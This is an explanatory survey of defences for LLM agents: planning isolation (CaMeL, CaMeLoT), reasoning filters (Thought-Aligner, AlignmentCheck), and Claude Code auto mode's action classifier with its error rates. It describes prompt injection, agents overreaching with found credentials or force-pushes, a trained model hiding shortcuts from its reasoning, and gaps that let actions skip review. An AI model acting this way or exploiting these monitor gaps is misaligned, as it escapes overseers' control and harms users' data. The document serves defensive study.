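| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL added little protection for the two strongest models in these tests. But the attacks were not adapted to the defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so they tested only control-flow integrity.

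On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Models that are better at planning seem to lose less when they plan in advance.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

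*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that also keeps untrusted text away from the model that holds the permissions, but doesn't fix the plan in advance. A trusted agent chooses its next step after each result, as in an ordinary agent loop. The harness replaces any untrusted result with a label such as #DATA0. The trusted agent can pass the label to a tool, or ask an untrusted agent with few or no permissions to extract something from the text the label stands for. The trusted agent receives the answer as another label.

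Sometimes the trusted agent has to read the text to know what to do. In Kim and colleagues' example, a user asks for a program to be found and installed, and the installation instructions are on a web page. The trusted agent can request the instructions as text to follow, and the harness then asks the user whether to trust them. The harness also asks before untrusted data is used in a sensitive call, for example as the body of an email.

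The agent completed 55.7 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without an attack succeeding, up from 27.8 per cent, averaged over four models from 2024. It took 63 per cent longer and used 91 per cent more tokens, the units of text that models process. Kim and colleagues also compared how often different designs interrupt the user.

| When the harness asks the user | Questions per task | Tasks successfully attacked |
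|---|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 4.11 | 0% |
| When untrusted data reaches a sensitive step or would direct the agent | 1.49 | 0% |
| When the agent calls another application outside its plan | 0.04 | 72% |
| Never | 0 | 81% |

Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the harness warned the user, so both zeros assume that the user refuses after a warning, which people do not reliably do. The design in the third row, IsolateGPT, has a plan but checks only for unplanned calls from one application to another. An attacker who misuses an application already in the plan triggers no warning, so the number of questions is low largely because IsolateGPT checks so little.

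### When the planner writes the overreach

CaMeL treats the planning model as trusted because no outsider's text reaches it, but the model can still misjudge what the user authorised. Asked to "clean up old branches", it could write a program that lists the branches on the server and deletes every one older than three months. The program would satisfy control-flow integrity, since only the user's request and the tool descriptions shaped it. If the operator's policy treated the team's own server as a trusted source, the interpreter would carry out every deletion.

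Someone therefore has to check the program against rules that the planning model did not write. Nikolaou and colleagues' successor to CaMeL, CaMeLoT, does this before the first tool call. It converts the program into a set of states, one for each point in the program, and a model checker searches every path through them for a violation. One of their rules concerns an agent that handles security alerts and can isolate a computer from the network:

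**AG**(*isolate* ⇒ *approval requested*).

**AG** means "at every point on every path". A path breaks the rule if the agent isolates a computer without first requesting approval. CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time and can't easily express such a rule. Other rules apply to the point where the agent stops, such as a requirement that it has resolved or escalated every incident ticket it opened.

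Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules and one unsafe plan to break each of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans from requests meant to produce bad ones. In one request, a user who was short of time told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT blocked the unsafe plan in all four tests, and CaMeL blocked it in none. The researchers had chosen rules beyond CaMeL's reach, so the scores mainly confirm that CaMeLoT's checker works. The user asked for the shortcut in the approval test, so that test does not measure how often a planning model overreaches by itself.

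The approval rule requires the program only to request approval before isolating the computer, not to check the answer. The paper's example of a safe plan requests approval and isolates the computer on the next line, without examining the response. Unless the approval tool halts the program when someone refuses, a plan could satisfy the rule and still isolate the computer after a refusal.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, including one that forbids any change the user did not ask for. That rule comes close to the set *A* of authorised actions in Qu and colleagues' definition of overreach. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly which tools needed to make changes in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. But like the policies that a model drafts for Progent, the rule may contain the same misreading of the request as the plan it checks.

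Odersky and colleagues go further and treat the planning model as a possible attacker. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala, and the compiler refuses to run any program that could send protected data to an unauthorised place. They gave two models 11 requests for secrets, some from users posing as an authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up secrets in 2 cases and MiniMax M2.5 in 8 without the protection, and neither leaked anything with it. The compiler's check works against a bad plan whatever its cause, but only for harms that the types describe. An agent that has permission to delete shared branches could still write a program that compiles and deletes them.

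A person can also review the program, and might notice the word "remote" in the branch plan. This is realistic for short programs, such as CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, which average 52 lines. But few users would closely read the plans that Foerster and colleagues needed for operating a computer, which average 213 lines and 40 branches, with about half the branches unused in any given run.

### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

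How well a fixed plan works depends on what the user leaves open. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into three kinds. In some, the user states both the action and its details, and a fixed plan works well. In others, the user states the action but the agent has to look up a detail, such as Bob's address, which the program can pass along without the planner reading it. In the rest, the action itself depends on what the agent finds, as in "do what Alice's email says", and a planner that can't read the email can't determine which tools to include.

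*AgentDyn* (2026) contains 60 shopping, coding and everyday tasks that all require the agent to adapt its plan, and reports severe losses for CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise attribute most of CaMeL's task failures to the plan being fixed before any data arrived. In some cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the main program carried on as if it had received the data it requested.

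A task can also look complete when it isn't. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to visit Dora's website and send her feedback on it. The planning model can't read the website, so it wrote the feedback in advance, praising the "clean design and user-friendly interface". The page contained one line about Dora, her email address and a planted instruction. The researchers present the run as a success because the agent ignored the instruction and sent a message.

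A planner can prepare for more situations by writing more branches into the plan. Foerster and colleagues did this for computer use, where a plan might first check whether a browser is open or a notice covers the page. Their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 28 per cent of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57 per cent when allowed five attempts. To reach the higher rate in practice, someone would have to pick out the successful attempt, and with real email or payments the other four would also have had effects.

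When the agent finds something that no branch covers, it can replan, ask or stop. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents must be able to replan, and that their policies must change along with the plan. Letting the planner read the new data exposes it to any text an attacker has put there, but without that data it may learn too little to plan better. Foerster and colleagues tried a system called Fides, which calls the planner again at every step but hides the tools' outputs from it. Fides succeeded about as often as the fixed plans with five attempts, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for the fixed plans.

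Replanning also gives an overeager planner another chance to extend its authority. A harness could treat a new plan as Progent treats a new policy and require approval if the plan adds any calls. CaMeLoT replans earlier, before any tool has run. When a program breaks a rule, the planner receives the path that broke it and writes a new version. Nikolaou and colleagues do not report how often these repairs succeed. A planner that learns which path failed may fix the underlying problem or merely add whatever call the rule requires.

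Asking the user makes sense when they know something the agent doesn't, such as whether to trust the installation instructions or whether "old branches" includes the shared ones. Stopping doesn't require anyone's attention, but it can leave work half done. For example, an agent might isolate a computer and then halt before telling anyone. Checking the plan before the run avoids some of these problems. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as such checks. Most of the other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can read a file.

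If the agent finds an extra local branch that fits the rule, the harness could let it continue, since the approved plan already covers that branch. If the agent finds that an old branch holds the only copy of someone's unfinished work, it should leave the branch alone and report it. If the agent proposes to delete something on the server, the harness should ask the user, even if the new plan includes a sensible reason.

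## Filtering the agent's reasoning while it works

Even with an approved plan, an agent makes many decisions during the run, and it often writes down its reasons. The harness can send this reasoning to a checker, usually a second language model, before carrying out the next tool call. The checker compares the agent's latest reasoning with the user's request and the run so far, and looks for an intention to do something the user did not authorise.

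Many agents produce a thought and a tool call together, so the harness has to hold the call until the checker has read the thought. If the checker finds nothing wrong, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the harness can stop the run, ask the agent to try again, insert a reminder, or replace the thought with a safer one.

### A credential found by chance

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a login bug and upload the fix to the team's server. The upload fails because the agent's access token has expired. The agent opens an old deployment script to see how the team uploads its code and finds an administrator's token in it. It writes: "My token has expired, but the one in the deployment script should work. I'll load it and try again."

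The tool call that comes with this thought loads the script's settings and repeats the upload command. It looks routine because many projects keep settings in a file that a command has to load first. Only the thought shows that the agent is using a token it happened to find.

- Pass: the harness runs the call, and the server probably records the upload under the administrator's name. The thought stays in the agent's context, so the agent may reach for the same token the next time a request fails.
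- Stop: nothing reaches the server. The finished fix stays on the user's machine until the user notices that the run has ended.
- New attempt: the harness discards the thought and the call and queries the model again. The failed upload and the contents of the script are still in the context, so the model may well have the same idea unless the harness explains what was wrong with it.
- Reminder: the harness adds a line such as "Use only credentials that the user gave you for this task." The agent reads this after its own thought and can change course, but nothing forces it to.
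- Rewrite: the checker replaces the thought with "My token has expired, and nobody gave me the one in the script, so I'll ask the user for a new one." The agent generates a new tool call from this version, and later steps build on it as if it were the agent's own. The harness should log the original as well, or anyone who investigates the run later will find no sign that the agent meant to use the token.

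The checker needs to see the user's request to judge any of this. If the user had allowed the agent to use the deployment token, the same thought would describe authorised work. The checker also runs too late to stop the agent from reading the token.

### Stopping the run

*Thought Cloning* (2023) trained an agent on software-generated examples to imitate thoughts as well as actions. Halting the agent whenever it declared a dangerous thought removed almost all of its unsafe behaviour. This worked because the agent's declared thoughts closely matched what it did next.

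Meta's AlignmentCheck, released in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) as part of a free set of security tools, does something similar for language-model agents. It compares the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the objective in the user's first prompt, and LlamaFirewall stops the agent if they no longer match. AlignmentCheck has no training data of its own and instead prompts a general-purpose model with a few worked examples. That model was Llama 4 Maverick, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI.

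AlignmentCheck detected 83 per cent of attacks in a private set, with a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent. LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.7 per cent, but that result also reflects a separate filter on incoming text. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), where IPI stands for indirect prompt injection, later tested AlignmentCheck alone, with GPT-4o as the agent. The attack success rate fell from 15.6 to 1.7 per cent on AgentDojo, but only from 31.0 to 13.8 per cent on Agent Security Bench. Agent Security Bench's lookalike tools, which also got some attacks past Progent, are hard for any defence that relies on recognising intent.

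Meta's researchers called AlignmentCheck "still experimental" when they released it, although the company was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

All of these tests used attacks by outsiders. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation says the tool looks for signs that something has hijacked the agent's goal. In the token example nothing has, because the agent is still trying to upload the fix, and the administrator's token is the quickest way. A checker that tests only whether the agent is pursuing the user's goal could reasonably let that thought through. To catch it, the operator would also have to give the checker a rule about credentials.

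A checker that stops the agent also interrupts harmless work when it is wrong. If it wrongly stopped 2.5 per cent of harmless steps, and each error were independent, an agent would complete 40 harmless steps without interruption only 36 per cent of the time. (Meta's 2.5 per cent comes from its own test set and may not be the rate per step.) In the *Taxonomy* comparison, one defence, Task Shield, raised far more false alarms than the others but hardly reduced the number of tasks completed. Task Shield checks tool calls, and when it flags one, it prompts the agent to refine the action instead of ending the run. False alarms therefore do less harm when a checker corrects the agent than when it ends the run.

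### Rewriting the thought

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Thought-Aligner, a small language model that corrects an agent's thoughts. Its main purpose is to stop agents from causing harm while following harmless instructions, for example by deleting important files. In slides about the work, Jiang and colleagues call blocking an action "too late" and ending the task "too coarse". A gate that blocks a call before it runs does act in time, but the bad idea stays in the agent's context, where it can shape later steps.

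At step *i*, the corrector *φ* receives the user's instruction *I*, the earlier thoughts and tool results *h*, and the new thought *T*. It returns a corrected thought:

*T′*ᵢ = *φ*(*I*, *h*ᵢ₋₁, *T*ᵢ).

The agent's own model *π* then generates its action again from its full context *c* and the corrected thought:

*A′*ᵢ = *π*(*c*ᵢ, *T′*ᵢ).

The harness runs *A′* and replaces *T* with *T′* in the history. The corrector never reads tool calls, so Thought-Aligner can't catch a harmful command that accompanies a harmless thought, and the agent still needs a gate.

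To create the training data, Jiang and colleagues had four large models write more than 20,000 tasks covering ten kinds of risk and then attempt them as agents. The models labelled each thought as safe or unsafe and suggested corrections. Human annotators looked for the earliest unsafe thought in a run and corrected it with as few changes as they could. This produced about 41,000 unsafe thoughts paired with corrections, and 33,000 safe thoughts that the corrector should repeat unchanged.

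Thought-Aligner learned to repeat safe thoughts before it learned to correct unsafe ones, so that it would not change every thought. The order seems to matter. In one comparison, the agent behaved safely in 97.2 per cent of cases with this two-stage training and in 85.4 per cent when the researchers mixed both kinds of example in a single stage. *MirrorGuard* (2026) also repeats safe thoughts word for word and rewrites unsafe ones, but for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

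The main test was ToolEmu, a set of 144 cases in which one language model simulates the tools and another grades the run. Many of the cases start from a harmless request, which makes ToolEmu a closer test of overreach than AgentDojo. Across six agent models, 43 to 69 per cent of runs were safe without protection, and 92 to 98 per cent were safe with the larger version of Thought-Aligner. The table shows results for two of the models and includes GuardAgent, which blocks actions, for comparison.

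| Agent's model | Measure | No defence | GuardAgent | Thought-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Safe runs | 43.1% | 84.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Helpful runs | 24.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Safe runs | 61.8% | 84.7% | 95.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Helpful runs | 35.4% | 22.2% | 44.4% |

Helpfulness rose with five of the six models and fell with GPT-4.1, but small differences in the helpfulness score mean little. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the same version of Thought-Aligner scored 39.6 per cent in one of the paper's comparisons and 59.7 per cent in another.

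Much larger models without special training did worse at the same job. When Llama 3.3 was the agent, 93.1 per cent of runs were safe with Thought-Aligner, 72.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the corrector, and 49.3 per cent with DeepSeek-R1, slightly below the rate with no corrector. Thought-Aligner was also faster, taking about a tenth of a second per thought, compared with 12 seconds for DeepSeek-R1. The agent then has to generate its tool call again, which adds to the delay.

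Thought-Aligner may perform less well outside these tests. Some of its training tasks came from templates in existing safety benchmarks, so it may have trained on tasks similar to the ones used to test it. Jiang and colleagues also report that it recognised 95.7 per cent of the thoughts that needed correcting in a validation set of 1,000. They drew that set from the unsafe thoughts, so the result gives little indication of how often Thought-Aligner rewrites harmless ones.

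### What happened in a later test

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested correctors on pairs of tasks that use the same tools and a similar workflow. One task in each pair looks risky but is authorised, and the other looks routine but leads to a forbidden action. A corrector that just makes the agent more cautious will do well on the tasks that look routine but badly on the authorised ones.

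They ran the released version of Thought-Aligner alongside their own corrector. Their training examples included thoughts in which an agent wrongly refused authorised work, with corrections that told it to continue. They also tried an untrained model as the corrector. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of authorised tasks the agent completed, and the second is the share of forbidden tasks it handled safely.

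| Agent's model | No corrector | Untrained corrector | Thought-Aligner | Yang and colleagues' corrector | GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 32.6 / 99.7 | 57.8 / 99.5 | 18.2 / 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 58.9 / 95.9 | 36.4 / 98.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 55.6 / 97.0 | 26.0 / 94.6 |
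| Nemotron Nano 9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 37.3 / 88.7 | 50.8 / 94.1 | 26.8 / 91.9 |

Thought-Aligner made all four agents safer, by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. These gains are much smaller than on ToolEmu, partly because the agents were safer to begin with. It also helped three of the four complete more authorised work. Training on wrongful refusals helped more with authorised work, without making any of these agents less safe on the forbidden tasks.

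In the GPT-5.5 row, the agent completed many more authorised tasks with the untrained corrector, but its safety on the forbidden ones fell from 99.5 to 87.6 per cent, so a corrector can evidently cause an agent to abandon a correct refusal. Yang and colleagues also pooled these tasks with ordinary harmless ones and openly harmful ones, and on this combined set even the trained corrector reduced GPT-5.5's safety from 99.4 to 95.5 per cent.

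In this benchmark, the user's request leads to the forbidden action, so the results measure whether an agent can recognise that an action is forbidden, not how often it adds a forbidden step on its own.

### Does the trace show what drives the action?

A filter on reasoning is useful only if the written thought is related to the next tool call. When Thought-Aligner changes the thought, the agent's behaviour changes, which is good evidence that the text influences what the agent does next. But adding a sentence to the user's prompt would also change the agent's behaviour, so this influence doesn't prove that the original thought gave the real or full reason for the original call.

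How much this matters depends on the question the checker is meant to answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes asking what steps a model took from asking why it behaved as it did. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's reasoning trace.) In the token example, the checker can verify that the agent opened the script, because the harness recorded it, but the harness has no record of the agent's motive. The agent might have used the token knowing it was off limits, or believing that the whole team shared it.

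According to the paper's title, monitoring can fail even on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. One reason may be that a model can decide to use a particular token in a few words or none, even when a difficult repair takes pages of written work.

Some reasoning traces are wrong without being deceptive. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a coding agent, RepairAgent, that wrote that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed, then wrote at the next step that the bug was still there. It ran on GPT-3.5, an old model that often made such mistakes. A checker that trusted the first statement would have been misled.

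Other reasoning never appears in the trace. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and other OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

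Even the reasoning that a model writes may not reach the checker. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what AI companies let their customers read as of May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its newest models returned neither by default. A customer's checker may therefore receive only one model's summary of another's reasoning, and the summary can leave out the clause about the token.

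Jiang and colleagues get around this by asking the agent to write a separate "Thought" before each action. If the model doesn't provide one, they summarise its reasoning trace and correct the summary. Either text can steer the next action, but a model that reasons privately may have chosen that action before it writes the thought that the filter checks.

When a filter misses something, the operator needs to know whether the trace lacked the information or the checker overlooked it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions that must all hold, and locates the failure by finding the first condition that doesn't. A better checker helps only if the agent wrote the evidence in the trace.

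### When the filter's verdicts reach training

A filter that only blocks leaves the model unchanged for the next run and does not reward it for keeping its plans out of the trace.

This changes if the filter's verdicts become part of training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score depends on the reasoning trace, a model can get the same reward for giving up a bad plan as for merely no longer mentioning it.

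*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google produced this effect by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning traces would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

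This was one training run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The direction of the effect is expected given how the penalty worked, and it means that a filter becomes less reliable as it raises fewer alarms.

A filter's verdicts can influence training even if developers don't set a penalty. If a company trains a new agent on saved runs that its filter passed, it selects for traces that the filter accepts, regardless of what the agent did. Similarly, an agent trained on thoughts that Thought-Aligner corrected could learn to write such thoughts, and the company would have to check separately whether the agent's actions had improved as much.

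If verdicts are kept out of training, the developer can't use them to train away the real overreach a filter finds. The developer can penalise the action instead of the reasoning, identifying it from the tool call and its effects. This is safer, but *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that training on the output alone may still affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Its own research found that traces also become less informative when the reward fails to measure what the developer wants.

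### When reading the trace helps

The agent's reasoning trace is most useful when a tool call could be acceptable or not depending on a fact the call leaves out, such as where a token came from or whether the agent has mistaken shared branches for the user's own. A checker could correct that last mistake in a sentence. The trace can also give early warning, since an agent may write down a plan several steps before the call that would carry it out.

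Reading the agent's reasoning trace adds little when the call is plainly forbidden, such as when the agent issues a command to delete a branch on the server after the user said "local branches only".

Reading an agent's reasoning can sometimes make decisions about its actions worse. A crude filter will stop an agent that considers using the administrator's token and decides against it, because the reasoning mentions something forbidden. A checker, like an issuer of permissions, can make a more dangerous error by accepting an overeager agent's sincere but mistaken explanation. This is a reason to hide the agent's reasoning from a model that judges its actions, as Anthropic does in auto mode.

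An operator can get most of the trace's benefit by letting a suspicious thought block a call that the gate would have allowed, but never letting a reassuring thought permit a call that the gate would have blocked. The filter can then lower the false-negative rate but not raise it, though it will add some false positives. If the gate missed 10 per cent of bad calls and the filter missed 17 per cent, and the errors were independent, 1.7 per cent would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because an agent that has misread the request is likely to produce both an ordinary-looking command and a thought that raises no suspicion.

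A corrector can turn a refusal into an action, so the gate has to check the tool call the agent generates after the correction as well as the one it first proposed.

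## Judging each action with a second model

An action classifier is a second model that judges whether a proposed tool call is authorised and safe. Fixed rules can match the text of a command, but they can't determine whether "clean up old branches" includes the branches on the server. A person could, but would have to answer a prompt for every risky command, so the classifier makes the judgement instead. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and both Anthropic and outside researchers have published error rates for it.

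### Which calls reach the classifier

Anthropic sorts tool calls into three tiers, and only the third involves the classifier.

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. The user can review them afterwards through version control, and checking each one would slow down ordinary coding.
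3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, edits outside the project and the launch of sub-agents.

Broad allow rules could let the most powerful commands skip the classifier. Many users, for example, have told Claude Code to run any Python command without asking. The harness therefore suspends such rules while auto mode is on. Narrow rules stay in force, though Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that one of them may still let through a destructive argument that nobody foresaw. A stricter setting sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which delays each one.

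The second tier also excludes edits to certain protected files, which go to the classifier even if the files are inside the project. These files include Git's own records, shell startup scripts, and Claude Code's settings, which an agent could change to loosen its own permissions.

### Two passes over each call

On the first pass, the classifier answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it clears the call, the harness runs the call. If it flags the call, the classifier reviews the same material with an instruction to reason before deciding. Only that final instruction differs, so the server can reuse most of the computation from the first pass.

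The fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what a call would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must judge the script's contents. It must also treat a chain of commands as one action. These instructions help somewhat with shell commands, which fixed rules handle badly. The rest of the prompt lists what the operator trusts, what to block and what to exempt. By default, the trusted list contains only the project and the servers already linked to it.

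In March 2026 auto mode had more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

- destroying or leaking data, for example by overwriting a branch's history on the server (a "force-push") or sending internal data outside;
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging or installing a new access key;
- crossing trust boundaries, for example by searching credential stores for usable tokens;
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing shared jobs that the agent didn't create.

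These rules are product decisions that change over time. The March list blocked pushing straight to the main branch, but Anthropic's documentation allowed it by default as of November 2026. The later list also forbids the agent from approving its own code changes or disabling a test that guards access control.

### When the user's words lift a block

The configuration guide gives the order in which the classifier applies its rules.

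1. Hard rules block a call whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private data to an untrusted destination.
2. Soft rules block a call unless one of the next two steps clears it.
3. Exceptions clear routine cases, such as installing a software package that the project already lists.
4. Explicit intent clears a call if the user directly and specifically described that action.

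The last step is the main defence against overreach, because a general request doesn't count as explicit intent. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. An approval covers only one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. The deletion in the branch example fails this test.

A user can also block actions by saying so in the conversation. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each verdict. If compaction has removed the message, both the classifier and the agent lose the restriction, so Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

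### Work handed to a sub-agent

When the main agent delegates a task, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the sub-agent's conversation. A classifier that read only that conversation would mistake an unauthorised task for one the user had authorised, so auto mode checks delegated work at three points.

- Before the sub-agent starts, the classifier judges the task description. At this point it still has the user's real messages to compare with the task.
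- While the sub-agent works, its calls go through the same tiers and rules as the main agent's.
- When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and its report, in case planted text has hijacked it along the way. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness puts a warning at the top of the report but still delivers it.

Only the first two checks can stop the sub-agent before it acts. The third runs after the sub-agent has acted, and its warning helps only if the main agent heeds it.

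### Withholding the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. The harness removes what the agent wrote about those calls and what the tools returned.

Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the call.

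Most planted instructions arrive in tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to some address, and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still compare the agent's action with what the user asked for. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

When Anthropic also included the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overreach, possibly because a longer transcript lets the agent's framing influence the verdict more. Removing the user's messages along with the agent's text and tool results led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

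The drawback of this design is that the classifier often lacks evidence of where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it from similar names. The harness supplies some of the missing evidence. For example, it runs `git status` before a command that could discard unsaved work and gives the classifier the result.

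In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge the same recorded actions with and without tool results. Even when the request stated exactly which jobs the agent could cancel, models that didn't see the tool results let through 60 per cent of the unauthorised cancellations, because they couldn't tell from a job number alone whose job it was. When the tool results were included, the models let through 4 per cent.

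When the request left the limits vague, tool results didn't help. The miss rate across all kinds of action was 58 per cent without them and 62 per cent with them. So withholding results seems to raise the miss rate most when the user has been precise. The experiment showed the models no planted text, so it doesn't measure how well withholding results protects against it.

### The March 2026 results

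Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real calls that Claude Code made for Anthropic employees, 52 real calls that overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching calls let through | Data leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass can only clear calls that the first one flagged, so it lowers the false-positive rate but can't lower the false-negative rate. Here it cleared about 95 per cent of the harmless calls that the first pass would have blocked, but it also more than doubled the share of overreaching calls that got through.

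In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but mistook something in the conversation for permission. In one case the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which doesn't mention overwriting history. In others the user had approved a similar action earlier. The agent had read a general request as permission for a specific dangerous action, and the classifier, which is also a Claude model, accepted that reading. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

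With only 52 actions, the 17 per cent is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about nine misses, so *p* = 9/52 = 0.173. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a 95 per cent range of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *n* is 52 and *z* is 1.96. This comes to 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The true rate for actions like these could therefore be half the published figure or nearly double it.

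The range accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found the 52 actions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to detect too.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 50 of them are dangerous, a share invented for illustration. With both passes, the classifier would let through 8 or 9 of the dangerous calls (17 per cent) and block about 40 of the 9,950 harmless ones (0.4 per cent).

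| | Dangerous calls that run | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | about 3 | about 846 |
| Both passes | 8 or 9 | about 40 |

The second pass prevents about 800 wrongful blocks but lets about five more dangerous calls run. That may be a good tradeoff if the five would delete old test files, but a very bad one if any of them would delete a company's live database. The rates don't measure how severe each dangerous call is. Because the sample is small, the number of dangerous calls that run could be anywhere from about 5 to 15.

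About half of the 81 or so blocks in this example would stop something dangerous. If only 5 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would still block about 40 harmless ones, and only about one block in eleven would be correct. The classifier would be no less accurate, but a user reviewing its blocks would reasonably conclude that it was usually wrong.

The false-positive rate also comes from use by Anthropic staff. A company that has not yet listed its trusted servers and storage will probably see more legitimate actions blocked, because auto mode treats unlisted destinations as external.

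### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with unclear limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel old computing jobs, restart unhealthy services, delete old files from cloud storage or clean up branches. Their wording ranges from an explicit command to a remark that some job "could use attention". The requests also vary in how many objects they might cover and whether those objects are in a test or live system. For each request, an answer key lists what the agent may change.

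The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. A model compared each action with the answer key, and a human who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
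| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The overall false-negative rate was 81.0 per cent (95 per cent range 73.8 to 87.4). Nearly half of the misses were file edits in the second tier, which the classifier never received. Almost all of these edits came from the cloud storage tasks. The test environment kept its list of stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a file, it edited the list instead. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as evasion, because the agent used the tool it had.

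As of November 2026, auto mode still let agents edit ordinary project files without review. Editing a local list would not normally delete anything from real cloud storage, but unreviewed edits matter in projects whose files control something live, such as a file that software uses to build a company's servers.

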